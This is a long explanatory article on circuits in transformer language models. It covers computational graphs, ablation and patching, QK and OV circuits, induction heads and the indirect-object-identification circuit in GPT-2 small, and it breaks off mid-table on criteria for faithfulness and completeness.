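# Circuits in transformer language models: what they are and how they are defined

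## A transformer drawn as a graph of computations

A circuit is a part of a neural network, usually a small subgraph of its computational graph, that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour. The nodes of the computational graph are the network's components, and the edges show which component's output feeds into which other component's input. Most current work on circuits is on transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. The behaviours are usually narrow, such as choosing the right form of a verb.

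A circuit lets researchers explain one behaviour without explaining the whole model. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note that earlier researchers had worked out everything a few very small networks do on their training inputs. They called doing the same for language models "currently intractable" and gave this as the reason for studying single tasks. This reason still largely holds. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe explanations of this kind as often incomplete and hard to extend to large models. But a circuit that does not behave like the full model on the task can mislead anyone who studies it, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Any definition of a circuit therefore has to specify what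 the graph is and how to test a part of it.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The model's weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes with those weights for a particular input.

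A transformer first turns each token into a vector that encodes the token and its position. In GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied most, this vector has 768 entries. The vector is the first term of a running sum at that token's position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of the transformer and describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits.

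Each layer contains two kinds of component. The first, the attention head, moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. It multiplies the stream at each position by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To compare the query qₜ at position t with the key kₛ at an earlier position s, the head computes qₜ · kₛ / √d, where d is the dimension of these vectors. A softmax turns these scores into weights that set how much of the value at each s the head carries over to t. A last matrix then maps the result back into the stream. In the text "The keys on the cabinet", a head could carry the information that the subject is plural from "keys" to "cabinet".

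The other component is the MLP, a feed-forward block that works on each token position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

### From a running sum to edges

The edges of the graph follow from the fact that every component adds its output to the stream and none overwrites it. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write out the step. Component i receives the current stream hᵢ and computes yᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ), and the stream becomes hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + yᵢ. Substituting the earlier steps into this one gives

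yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + y₂ + … + yᵢ₋₁),

where y₀ is the vector that the input supplies. Take the third component in a row. Its input is y₀ + y₁ + y₂, so the output of the first component reaches it directly, whatever the second component did in between. The first component can also affect the third indirectly, by changing y₂. The graph accordingly has an edge from 1 to 3 as well as a path through 2, and in general there is an edge from every component to every later one, however many layers lie between them.

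Each attention head contributes a separate term to the sum, so each head is a separate node in the graph. Programmers usually stack the results of all heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no edges connect them. In GPT-2, each layer's MLP runs after that layer's heads and receives all their outputs.

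The graph is directed, because each edge runs one way, from the component that produces a signal to the one that receives it. It is also acyclic, meaning that no chain of edges leads from a node back to itself, so the model can compute the nodes in order, each exactly once. When a model writes a long text, it feeds its own output back in as input, but each new token requires a new run through the graph. Barez and colleagues observe that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to capture.

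Drawing the model this way does not change what it computes. Standard software keeps only the running total of the nodes' outputs, but changing a single edge requires keeping those outputs separate. Bhaskar and colleagues store a list of all earlier outputs and sum them again to form each node's input, which takes more memory. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tested a similar rewriting on models from four families. The summed outputs of the heads matched those of the original attention blocks to within 6 parts in 10 million, and the final logits matched to within 6 parts in 10,000.

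Layer normalisation complicates this picture. It rescales the stream before each component uses it, and the scaling factor depends on the whole stream. For a fixed input, the factor scales all contributions equally, so Barez and colleagues, like most of the literature, leave it out of the notation. But changing one contribution slightly changes the factor for all the others, so the edges are not quite as independent as the sum suggests.

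An edge in the full graph also means only that a signal reaches a component, which may not use it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined circuits in the Pythia family of language models and found that 62.2 per cent of edges skip at least one layer in the 70-million-weight model and 88.7 per cent in the 410-million-weight one. These shares are roughly what the layout alone would lead one to expect. The models have 6 and 24 layers, and about 67 per cent of all pairs of layers in the smaller model and 92 per cent in the larger are more than one step apart. The figures are reason enough to keep long-range edges in the graph, but they are not evidence that models favour them.

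### Counting the edges in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP (*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, 2024). A graph with one node for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs, plus one for the input and one for the output, has 158 nodes.

The number of edges is the total number of signals the nodes receive. The input adds one term to the stream, and each complete layer adds 13. A head in layer l therefore receives 13(l − 1) + 1 signals. The MLP in the same layer also receives the outputs of that layer's 12 heads, for a total of 13l. The output node receives a signal from each of the other 157 nodes. Adding these up over the 12 layers and the output node gives 11,611 edges, if each head has a single input.

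| Receiving node | Signals received by each | Edges with one input per head | Edges with query, key and value apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, 12 in each layer l | 13(l − 1) + 1 | 10,440 | 31,320 |
| MLP, one in each layer l | 13l | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Output | 157 | 157 | 157 |
| Total | | 11,611 | 32,491 |

The last column counts the edges into each attention head's query, key and value separately. A head uses the stream for all three, but an earlier component may matter for only one of them. For example, it might influence which position the head attends to but contribute nothing to the information the head moves. Researchers therefore commonly draw three edges from every earlier component to each head, which triples the first row of the table and leaves the other rows unchanged. Hanna and colleagues give the resulting total of 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, and *Mechanistic Unveiling of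 Transformer Circuits* (2025) reports it together with the 158 nodes.

Other choices give very different totals for the same model. Senthil Kumar lets all 12 heads of a layer share one input but keeps their outputs separate, and counts 2,041 edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position, so the size of the graph depends on the length of the prompt. For one set of prompts, the average is about 593,000 edges. If every MLP neuron is a node, there are about 630 million candidate connections, according to Wang's *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026).

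All of these graphs are valid. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that many equivalent graphs can represent any given model's computation, at different levels of detail. Conmy and colleagues likewise have the researcher choose the level of detail before searching for a circuit, depending on how fine an explanation is wanted. The edges must respect which computations feed into which in the model, but more than one graph meets this requirement.

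The choice of graph affects how to interpret a circuit's size. A hundred edges make up about 5 per cent of the 2,041-edge graph and 0.3 per cent of the 32,491-edge one, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which graph it refers to. A circuit can still leave out most of a graph's edges. For the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, the search program of Conmy and colleagues kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. This reduction matters more in larger models, which can have far more edges. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 13 billion weights.

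### Ablation and patching

To find out whether a node or an edge matters for a behaviour, researchers change it and observe the effect on the model's output. Ablation replaces a node's output, or the signal on an edge, with a value that carries no information about the current input. Patching replaces an activation with the one the model had on another input.

Hanna and colleagues use a pair of prompts in which the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". A toy model for this task could have one attention head and one MLP, and each signal at the last word could be a single number. A positive total at the output favours "are" and a negative one favours "is". The input node sends 1 for both prompts because both end in "cabinet". The head retrieves the subject's grammatical number and sends 4 for plural and −4 for singular. The MLP adds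 the signals from the input node and the head and halves the result. The output node adds the signals from all three.

| Run | Head's signal to the MLP | Head's signal to the output | MLP's signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural prompt, untouched | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Singular prompt, untouched | −4 | −4 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Plural prompt, head ablated with 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Plural prompt, head patched from the singular | −4 | −4 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
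| Plural prompt, only the edge from head to output patched | 4 | −4 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Plural prompt, only the edge from head to MLP patched | −4 | 4 | −1.5 | 3.5 |

Ablating the head with 0, the average of its two values, removes the information about number. The total falls to 1.5, which slightly favours "are" regardless of the subject. Patching the head from the singular prompt makes the answer wrong, because the rest of the model now receives a signal that the subject is singular. The two interventions can therefore give different impressions of how much a component matters, and researchers disagree about which replacement value is best.

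The last two rows show what patching edges reveals beyond patching nodes. Patching the head as a node amounts to patching all its outgoing edges at once, while patching one edge changes only what a single receiver gets. In the toy model, patching the direct edge to the output causes a drop of 8 and patching the edge to the MLP causes a drop of 4, which together make up the drop of 12 from patching the whole head. The effects add up this way only because the toy MLP is linear. Real MLPs are nonlinear, so two edges that each have little effect when patched alone may have a large effect when patched together.

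Patching can also serve as ablation, because an activation from the singular prompt carries no information about whether the present subject is plural. Many researchers remove edges from the graph this way. When Bhaskar and colleagues cut the edge from j to i, for example, they replace the term yⱼ in the sum with the value component j had on the contrasting prompt, instead of dropping it. This keeps the sum close to what component i normally receives. To test a proposed circuit, researchers patch every edge outside it at once, run the model on "The keys on the cabinet", and check whether it still favors "are" about as strongly as before.

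## Where the idea came from: image models in 2020, transformers in 2021

The word "circuit" came to transformers from research on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They proposed studying individual neurons and the connections between them, much as cell biologists study cells. Most interpretability research at the time looked instead for simple explanations of a whole network.

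"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them. A feature is a direction in the activations of one layer, either a single neuron or a weighted combination of several. An edge joins two features in adjacent layers. Between two neurons, its strength is the weight from one to the other. Between two combinations n₁ and n₂, it is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W holds all the weights between the two layers. For example, if one feature combines neurons a and b with weights of 0.5 each, the other is neuron c, and the network's weights from a and b to c are 0.6 and 0.2, the edge has strength 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

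Under this definition, a subgraph was worth calling a circuit if its weights made sense once one knew what the features were. The definition does not mention a task. The requirement that a circuit reproduce a given behaviour came later, with the subgraph definition for language models.

### Curve detectors and three claims

The best-studied example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Their main inputs are cruder curve and line detectors in earlier layers. InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every place in the image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, here 5 by 5, with one for each relative position. When an early and a later detector share an orientation, the positive weights trace out the curve, and the weights around them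 are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore becomes active when the early detector responds to short pieces of curve all along the arc. When the two orientations are opposed, the weights along the arc are negative.

Olah and colleagues tested this account by using it to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand. The handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. This is good evidence that the algorithm they describe can detect curves, but weaker evidence that the description is complete, because the trained network also has many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

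They generalised from such cases to three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and people can understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can understand too.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. They called this universality.

The evidence for these claims was stronger for some neurons than for others. "Zoom In" gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves, including that images optimised to activate them reliably came out as curves. Other neurons responded to several unrelated things, such as one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. These neurons make circuits harder to read, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. Some of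 this mixing seemed to serve a purpose. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. "Zoom In" called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

Universality had the least support. The same curve detectors appeared in four image models (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but Olah and colleagues described this evidence as anecdotal. It also covered only features. To show that circuits recur, they would have had to find the same pattern of weights between matching features in each model.

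### From zero layers to one

At the end of 2021, Elhage and colleagues, again including Chris Olah, applied the approach to transformers. They could not reuse the earlier definition as it was. The residual stream has no natural axes, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This makes a single entry of the stream a poor candidate for a feature. Attention heads also had no counterpart in the image models. The researchers therefore began with very small transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs. Most had 12 heads per layer, with 64 entries in each query, key and value, and 768 in the residual stream.

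Let E be the matrix that turns a token into its vector, and U the final matrix that produces the logits. Let Q, K, V and O be a head's query, key, value and output matrices. Finally, let xₜ be the token at position t, represented as a column with a 1 in that token's row and zeros elsewhere.

A model with zero layers applies U directly after E, so its logits at position t are UExₜ and depend only on the current token. The best it can do is learn how often one token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

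In a model with one layer, let Aₕ(t, s) be the attention weight that head h at position t gives to position s. Once the heads have added their outputs, the stream at t is

Exₜ + Σₕ Σₛ Aₕ(t, s) OₕVₕExₛ.

Multiplying every term by U gives the logits:

UExₜ + Σₕ Σₛ Aₕ(t, s) UOₕVₕExₛ.

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term for every route from the input to the output. The direct term, UE, is the entire zero-layer model. Each of the 12 heads adds one term, so the one-layer model has 13.

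### The QK and OV circuits

Each head's term depends on two products of weight matrices. The OV circuit, UOVE, determines how a token changes the logits once a head attends to it. The QK circuit, EᵀQᵀKE, determines how strongly a head at one token attends to another. Before division by √d, the score between positions t and s is xₜᵀEᵀQᵀKExₛ, which is the entry of the QK circuit for those two tokens.

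Both products are tables with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. They come from the weights alone, so a researcher can look up an entry without running the model. With about 50,000 tokens, however, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

Combining an entry from each table gives a skip-trigram, a pattern of three tokens in which the first may lie anywhere earlier in the text and the other two are adjacent. In one example, a head at the token "K" attends to an earlier "Israel" and raises the logit of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset". Many skip-trigrams were forms of copying, in which a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Some heads handled names that the tokeniser keeps whole after a space but splits otherwise. At the fragment "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and predicts "alph".

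A head stores its skip-trigrams in two separate tables, which causes predictable errors. Elhage and colleagues observed that a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". As an invented example, suppose the head attends to "keep" with weight 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and that the OV entries for "keep" are 4 for "mind" and 3 for "bay". The head multiplies the attention weight by the OV entry, so it adds 2.0 to the logit for "in mind" and 1.2 for "at bay", but also 1.5 for "in bay" and 1.6 for "at mind".

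| Present token | Attention to "keep" | Added to the logit of "mind" | Added to the logit of "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| at | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

After "at", the head still favours "mind" over "bay". The current token can change how much the head adds overall but not how it ranks the continuations. Another term could correct this. For instance, the direct term might favour "bay" after "at", but it would also do so in texts without "keep".

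To measure copying across a whole table, they looked at the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in 10 of the 12 heads the eigenvalues were clearly mostly positive. The measure is imperfect because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of some tokens when the head attends to them. Inspecting the tables directly led to the same conclusion about these heads.

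This is a near-complete but long account of the one-layer model's computation. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding it to understanding a giant linear regression, where each step is clear but nobody can keep all the numbers in mind. Individual entries can also be misleading. For example, a head may have a weight of zero for a useful skip-trigram because another head already supplies it.

### Two layers and 169 terms

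With a second layer, heads can use the output of heads in the first. At each layer, information can either stay in the stream or pass through one of 12 heads, which makes 13 options. Two layers therefore give 13 × 13 = 169 terms in the expansion.

| Route from token to logits | Number of terms | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | UE |
| Through one head, in either layer | 24 | UOₕVₕE |
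| Through a head in layer 1, then one in layer 2 | 144 | UO₂V₂O₁V₁E |

Each additional layer multiplies the number of routes by 13, which is one reason researchers studying larger models usually count edges instead.

The 144 two-head terms act like additional heads. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, together they move information from two tokens back. To find out whether such terms matter, Elhage and colleagues recorded all the attention patterns in one run of the model and kept them fixed in three more. In the first of these, they added zeros to the stream in place of the heads' outputs, which left only the direct term, but saved what each head would have written. In the second, they added these saved outputs instead, which brought in the 24 single-head terms, and saved the heads' new outputs. In the third, they added those new outputs, which brought in the two-head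 terms as well. The change in prediction error from one run to the next measures what each group contributes. The two-head terms contributed little in this model, and the most important single-head terms were those from layer 2.

The layers still interacted. The 144 terms cover only layer 1's influence on the values of the layer-2 heads. Layer 1 also influences their queries and keys, which changes where they attend. Because the sum takes the attention patterns as given, this influence is hidden inside the weights Aₕ(t, s). Seeing it requires expanding a layer-2 head's QK circuit in the same way as the logits. The most important interaction in the two-layer model was of this kind.

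### The induction circuit

The interaction allows the model to continue a sequence that has occurred before. The survey *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text in which the name Dursley occurs as the three tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When the text later reaches "Mr D" again, the model should predict "urs".

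Two heads do this together. The previous-token head, in layer 1, attends from each position to the one before it and writes the previous token's identity into the stream. The stream at "urs" then contains both "urs" and the information that the token before it was "D". The induction head, in layer 2, forms its query from the current token, the final "D", and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote.

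| Position | Token | Previous token, as written by the layer-1 head | Match with the query "D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | none | no |
| 2 | D | Mr | no |
| 3 | urs | D | yes |
| 4 | ley | urs | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 3. The value there comes from the token "urs" itself, and the head's OV circuit copies that token, raising its logit. A head that compared tokens directly would attend to position 2 instead and copy "D".

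The formula for the attention score shows the same division of labour. If the previous-token head puts all its attention on the token before, the score of position s for the induction head is

xₜᵀEᵀQ₂ᵀK₂Exₛ + xₜᵀEᵀQ₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁Exₛ₋₁,

where the subscripts 1 and 2 on the matrices stand for the heads in layers 1 and 2. The first part compares the present token with the token at s. The second compares it with the token before s, and this part is large when the two are the same. It contains the matrices of both heads, so a researcher can calculate from the weights which tokens count as a match.

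Elhage and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. In one test, they gave the model a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times, so the model could not rely on what it had learned about which words tend to follow one another. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence. This is a demanding test of what the heads do, but it does not show how they do it.

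To check the mechanism, the researchers examined the weights. Copying requires mostly positive eigenvalues in the OV circuit, and matching a token with itself requires them in the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head. The induction heads scored extremely high on both measures. This test was not circular, even though the researchers had first picked out these heads because the previous-token head strongly affected their keys. A strong effect can have either sign, so the selection did not force the eigenvalues to be positive.

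The evidence that only these heads interacted was less reliable. To measure how strongly a layer-1 head affects the keys of a layer-2 head, the researchers compared the size of the product Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁ with the sizes of Q₂ᵀK₂ and O₁V₁ separately. At first they found only one substantial effect, that of a single layer-1 head on the induction heads' keys. They later found a bug in the software they had used for this comparison. In the corrected results, the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The trained model therefore used a somewhat larger circuit than the two-head one, which is the simplest form of the mechanism.

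### One word for two things

"Circuit" has two meanings in this work. The QK and OV circuits are products of matrices, and every head has one of each whatever the input, even when the head contributes nothing to the answer. The induction circuit is a group of heads working together, and it has an effect only on suitable inputs. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

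The two meanings are related, because expanding the induction head's QK circuit reveals its dependence on the previous-token head. But a matrix product describes what a head would do with any pair of tokens, while calling a group of heads a circuit is a proposal about which parts of the model produce a certain behaviour. An induction head's attention pattern alone would not be enough for such a proposal, because it shows attention to "urs" but not the layer-1 head that made "urs" the right place to attend.

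Later authors have developed both meanings. O'Neill (2025), in *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor*, uses category theory to describe circuits as chains of linear maps. This fits the matrix products well, but the framework leaves out the softmax, so it cannot represent how a head favours one position over the others. According to Rai and colleagues, the other meaning became common when researchers on language models extended the term from connections between features to connections between the outputs of components such as heads. An induction head is one such component, whether or not it also represents a single feature, as a curve detector seems to.

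### What the simplifications cost

The largest simplification was to leave out the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues expected to understand less than the remaining third without them, because many heads exchange information with MLPs. The expansion can follow a signal to the input of an MLP neuron but no further, because the nonlinear function acts on the sum of all signals and its result does not split into one term per route. The researchers also had trouble finding MLP neurons with a clear meaning. In a comment added in 2023, Olah called this the paper's biggest weakness and mentioned superposition, the problem he had met in image models, as the suspected cause.

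Holding the attention patterns fixed makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. The resulting sum is exact for the text that supplied the patterns, but it can be wrong for any other text. If the first "D" in the Dursley example were changed to "B", the fixed pattern would still have the induction head attend to "urs" and promote it. In the real model, the match would disappear and the head would attend elsewhere. Explaining why a head attends where it does therefore requires expanding its QK circuit separately.

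Most of layer normalisation can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights, so leaving it out matters less. But paths through different layers are scaled by different factors, so it is hard to compare their importance by the size of their matrix products.

The models also treated position unusually, using it to compute queries and keys but keeping it out of the residual stream. GPT-2 puts position into the stream, and Elhage and colleagues note that this permits a second way of building induction heads, in which positions serve as something like addresses. A head in GPT-2 that continues repeated sequences therefore might not use the mechanism they described for these models.

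In the follow-up study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) dealt with this uncertainty by changing the definition of an induction head, conceding that the earlier one had been "a bit vague". The new definition requires two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. This test works on a model of any size, with or without MLPs, but it does not show which other heads are involved.

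Olsson and colleagues used the definition to ask how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, meaning that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than early ones. They ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads across 34 transformers. Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, and they considered the evidence strong and causal for small models without MLPs. For large models, they had only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They found it much harder to derive the exact circuits from the weights of models with many layers and MLPs.

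## The circuit as a subgraph: indirect objects in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose one behaviour of GPT-2 small and looked for the components that produce it, rather than deriving circuits from the weights. The subgraph definition comes from this study. Most researchers on language models now use it, although current models are far larger than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

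### Choosing between two names

The behaviour is indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule that gives the answer is to list the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a short list of common words. "Mary" comes first in half the patterns and "John" in the other half. Every name is a single token, so each position plays the same grammatical role in all sentences from one template.

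"Interpretability in the Wild" scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The average over 100,000 prompts was 3.56. A difference of this size makes "Mary" about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as "John". The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name on 99.3 per cent of the prompts, but the correct name's average probability was only 49 per cent, because many other words can follow "to". A component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change the logit difference, so the score measures how the model chooses between the names and leaves out how it predicts that a name is likely to come next.

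### Running the circuit on its own

The nodes in this study are attention heads at particular token positions. To run a circuit C on a prompt, the researchers ablate every head node outside C and record the logits. This turns the subgraph into a function that they can compare with the whole model.

Each ablated node receives its average activation over a reference set. The reference sentences use the same templates but three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", so no name is the right answer. Averaging over the IOI prompts would have removed too little, because they all repeat a name and the average would have preserved that information. The researchers also averaged within each template, which keeps the sentence's grammar intact. They tried replacing activations with zero and got noisy results. Later researchers have disputed how far a circuit's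 score depends on choices like these.

The researchers left the MLPs in place throughout because they were interested in how information moves between positions, and only attention heads can move it. The MLPs still affect performance on the task. Ablating the first one reverses the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the others together lowers it to −1.1.

### From the repeated name to the answer

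The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Layer and head numbers start at zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

| Group | Heads | Position | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Record that "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
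| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | Mostly take over when the name movers are gone |

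In the example sentence, the duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", because a previous-token head has recorded at "went" that the token before it was "John". An induction head would ordinarily promote "went" as the next word, but in this circuit later heads use its output as a pointer to the position of the first "John".

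The signal is now in the residual stream at the second "John", but the model predicts the next word at the final "to". The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") move the signal there. The name movers form their queries from the stream at "to", and the signal reduces their attention to "John". On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and they copy that name into the output. The negative name movers partly cancel this effect. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the training loss when the model is wrong.

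The researchers found the heads in the reverse order, starting from the logits, with a technique they call path patching. It measures the effect of one head on a chosen receiver, such as the logits or another head's query, when no other head passes the effect on. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on a reference sentence and save the activations.
2. Do the same for the IOI sentence.
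3. Run the IOI sentence again with every head frozen at its saved output, except the head under study, which gets its output from the reference sentence. Record what the receiver would compute.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

Patching the direct path to the logits identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, whose removal lowered the score, and heads 10.7 and 11.10, whose removal raised it. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries then identified the four S-inhibition heads, and further rounds worked back to the early layers in the same way.

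To test whether the name movers copy names, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by a name mover's OV matrix and converted the result into logits. The name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

They also separated two things the S-inhibition heads could be sending: which name to avoid, and which position. Suppose the model reads the usual prompt, but the S-inhibition heads' outputs come from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The name to avoid is still "John", but the position is now the one where "Mary" stands in the original. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". When the position was right and the name random, it was still 2.45. Wang and colleagues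 summarise six such tests as

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n,

where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and n is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. The position matters more than twice as much as the name.

This is strong evidence for the later half of the circuit, but the evidence for the earlier half is weaker. The researchers did not have time to check the weights to see how the duplicate-token and induction heads do what their attention patterns suggest. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

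### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, though they had expected the model to fail. They repeated the path patching and found that other heads were now writing "Mary" into the output. They selected the eight strongest heads outside the existing groups, using a 2 per cent cut-off that they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers.

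Four of the eight backup heads behave like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two mainly attend to "John". The negative name movers also changed, subtracting less from the score, and head 10.7 began to add to it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced this change to the name movers, whose output controls how much the negative heads subtract. It found that the backup heads compensate by a different mechanism.

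Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and found a somewhat larger drop, from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise kept the score up, they ablated the name movers again, this time holding the backup heads at their normal outputs, and the score fell by a further 0.57.

Wang and colleagues thought this compensation might be caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, because a model with spare components would perform better under it. They did not establish whether this was the cause or whether the effect was specific to their case. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation in several models and on ordinary text, though it was noisy and incomplete.

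Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backup heads stay idle until they are needed, as their name suggests. They weakened the signal from an important component in steps instead of deleting it, mostly in larger models that were judging statements true or false. The contributions of many later components changed linearly with the signal, with no point at which they switched on. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also changed linearly, and all seven contributed more as the signal weakened. On this view, the compensating heads respond to the signal in the normal model too, and ablation only makes the response visible. The results of Gong and colleagues fit this fairly well, since the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before the ablation and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed.

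Either way, the backup heads pose a problem for the definition. The model chooses "Mary" almost as well without the name movers, so a test that ablates heads and looks for a drop would miss their importance. A circuit without the backup heads could reproduce the normal score and still give a wrong prediction of what happens when the name movers fail. (Backups of this kind are different from rival circuits, which can each do the whole task in the same model.)

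### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues responded by requiring more of a circuit than a good score. Let M be the whole model and F(C) the average logit difference of circuit C over the IOI prompts. The notation C∖K means C with the nodes in K ablated as well. The three criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The circuit scores about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small. The two still score alike after the same nodes have been ablated in both.
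- **Minimality:** for every node v in C, there is a subset K of the other nodes for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each node makes a difference in at least one setting.

Faithfulness is the special case of completeness in which K is empty. It requires the circuit to match the model's performance, so a circuit that outperforms the model is also less faithful. "Small" and "large" have no fixed thresholds.

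A toy model shows why all three are useful. Suppose it has three nodes, A, B and D, and its score is 3 if A or B is working and 0 if neither is. D has no effect on the score.

| Circuit | Score of circuit | Score of model | Circuit after ablating A | Model after ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A, B and D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

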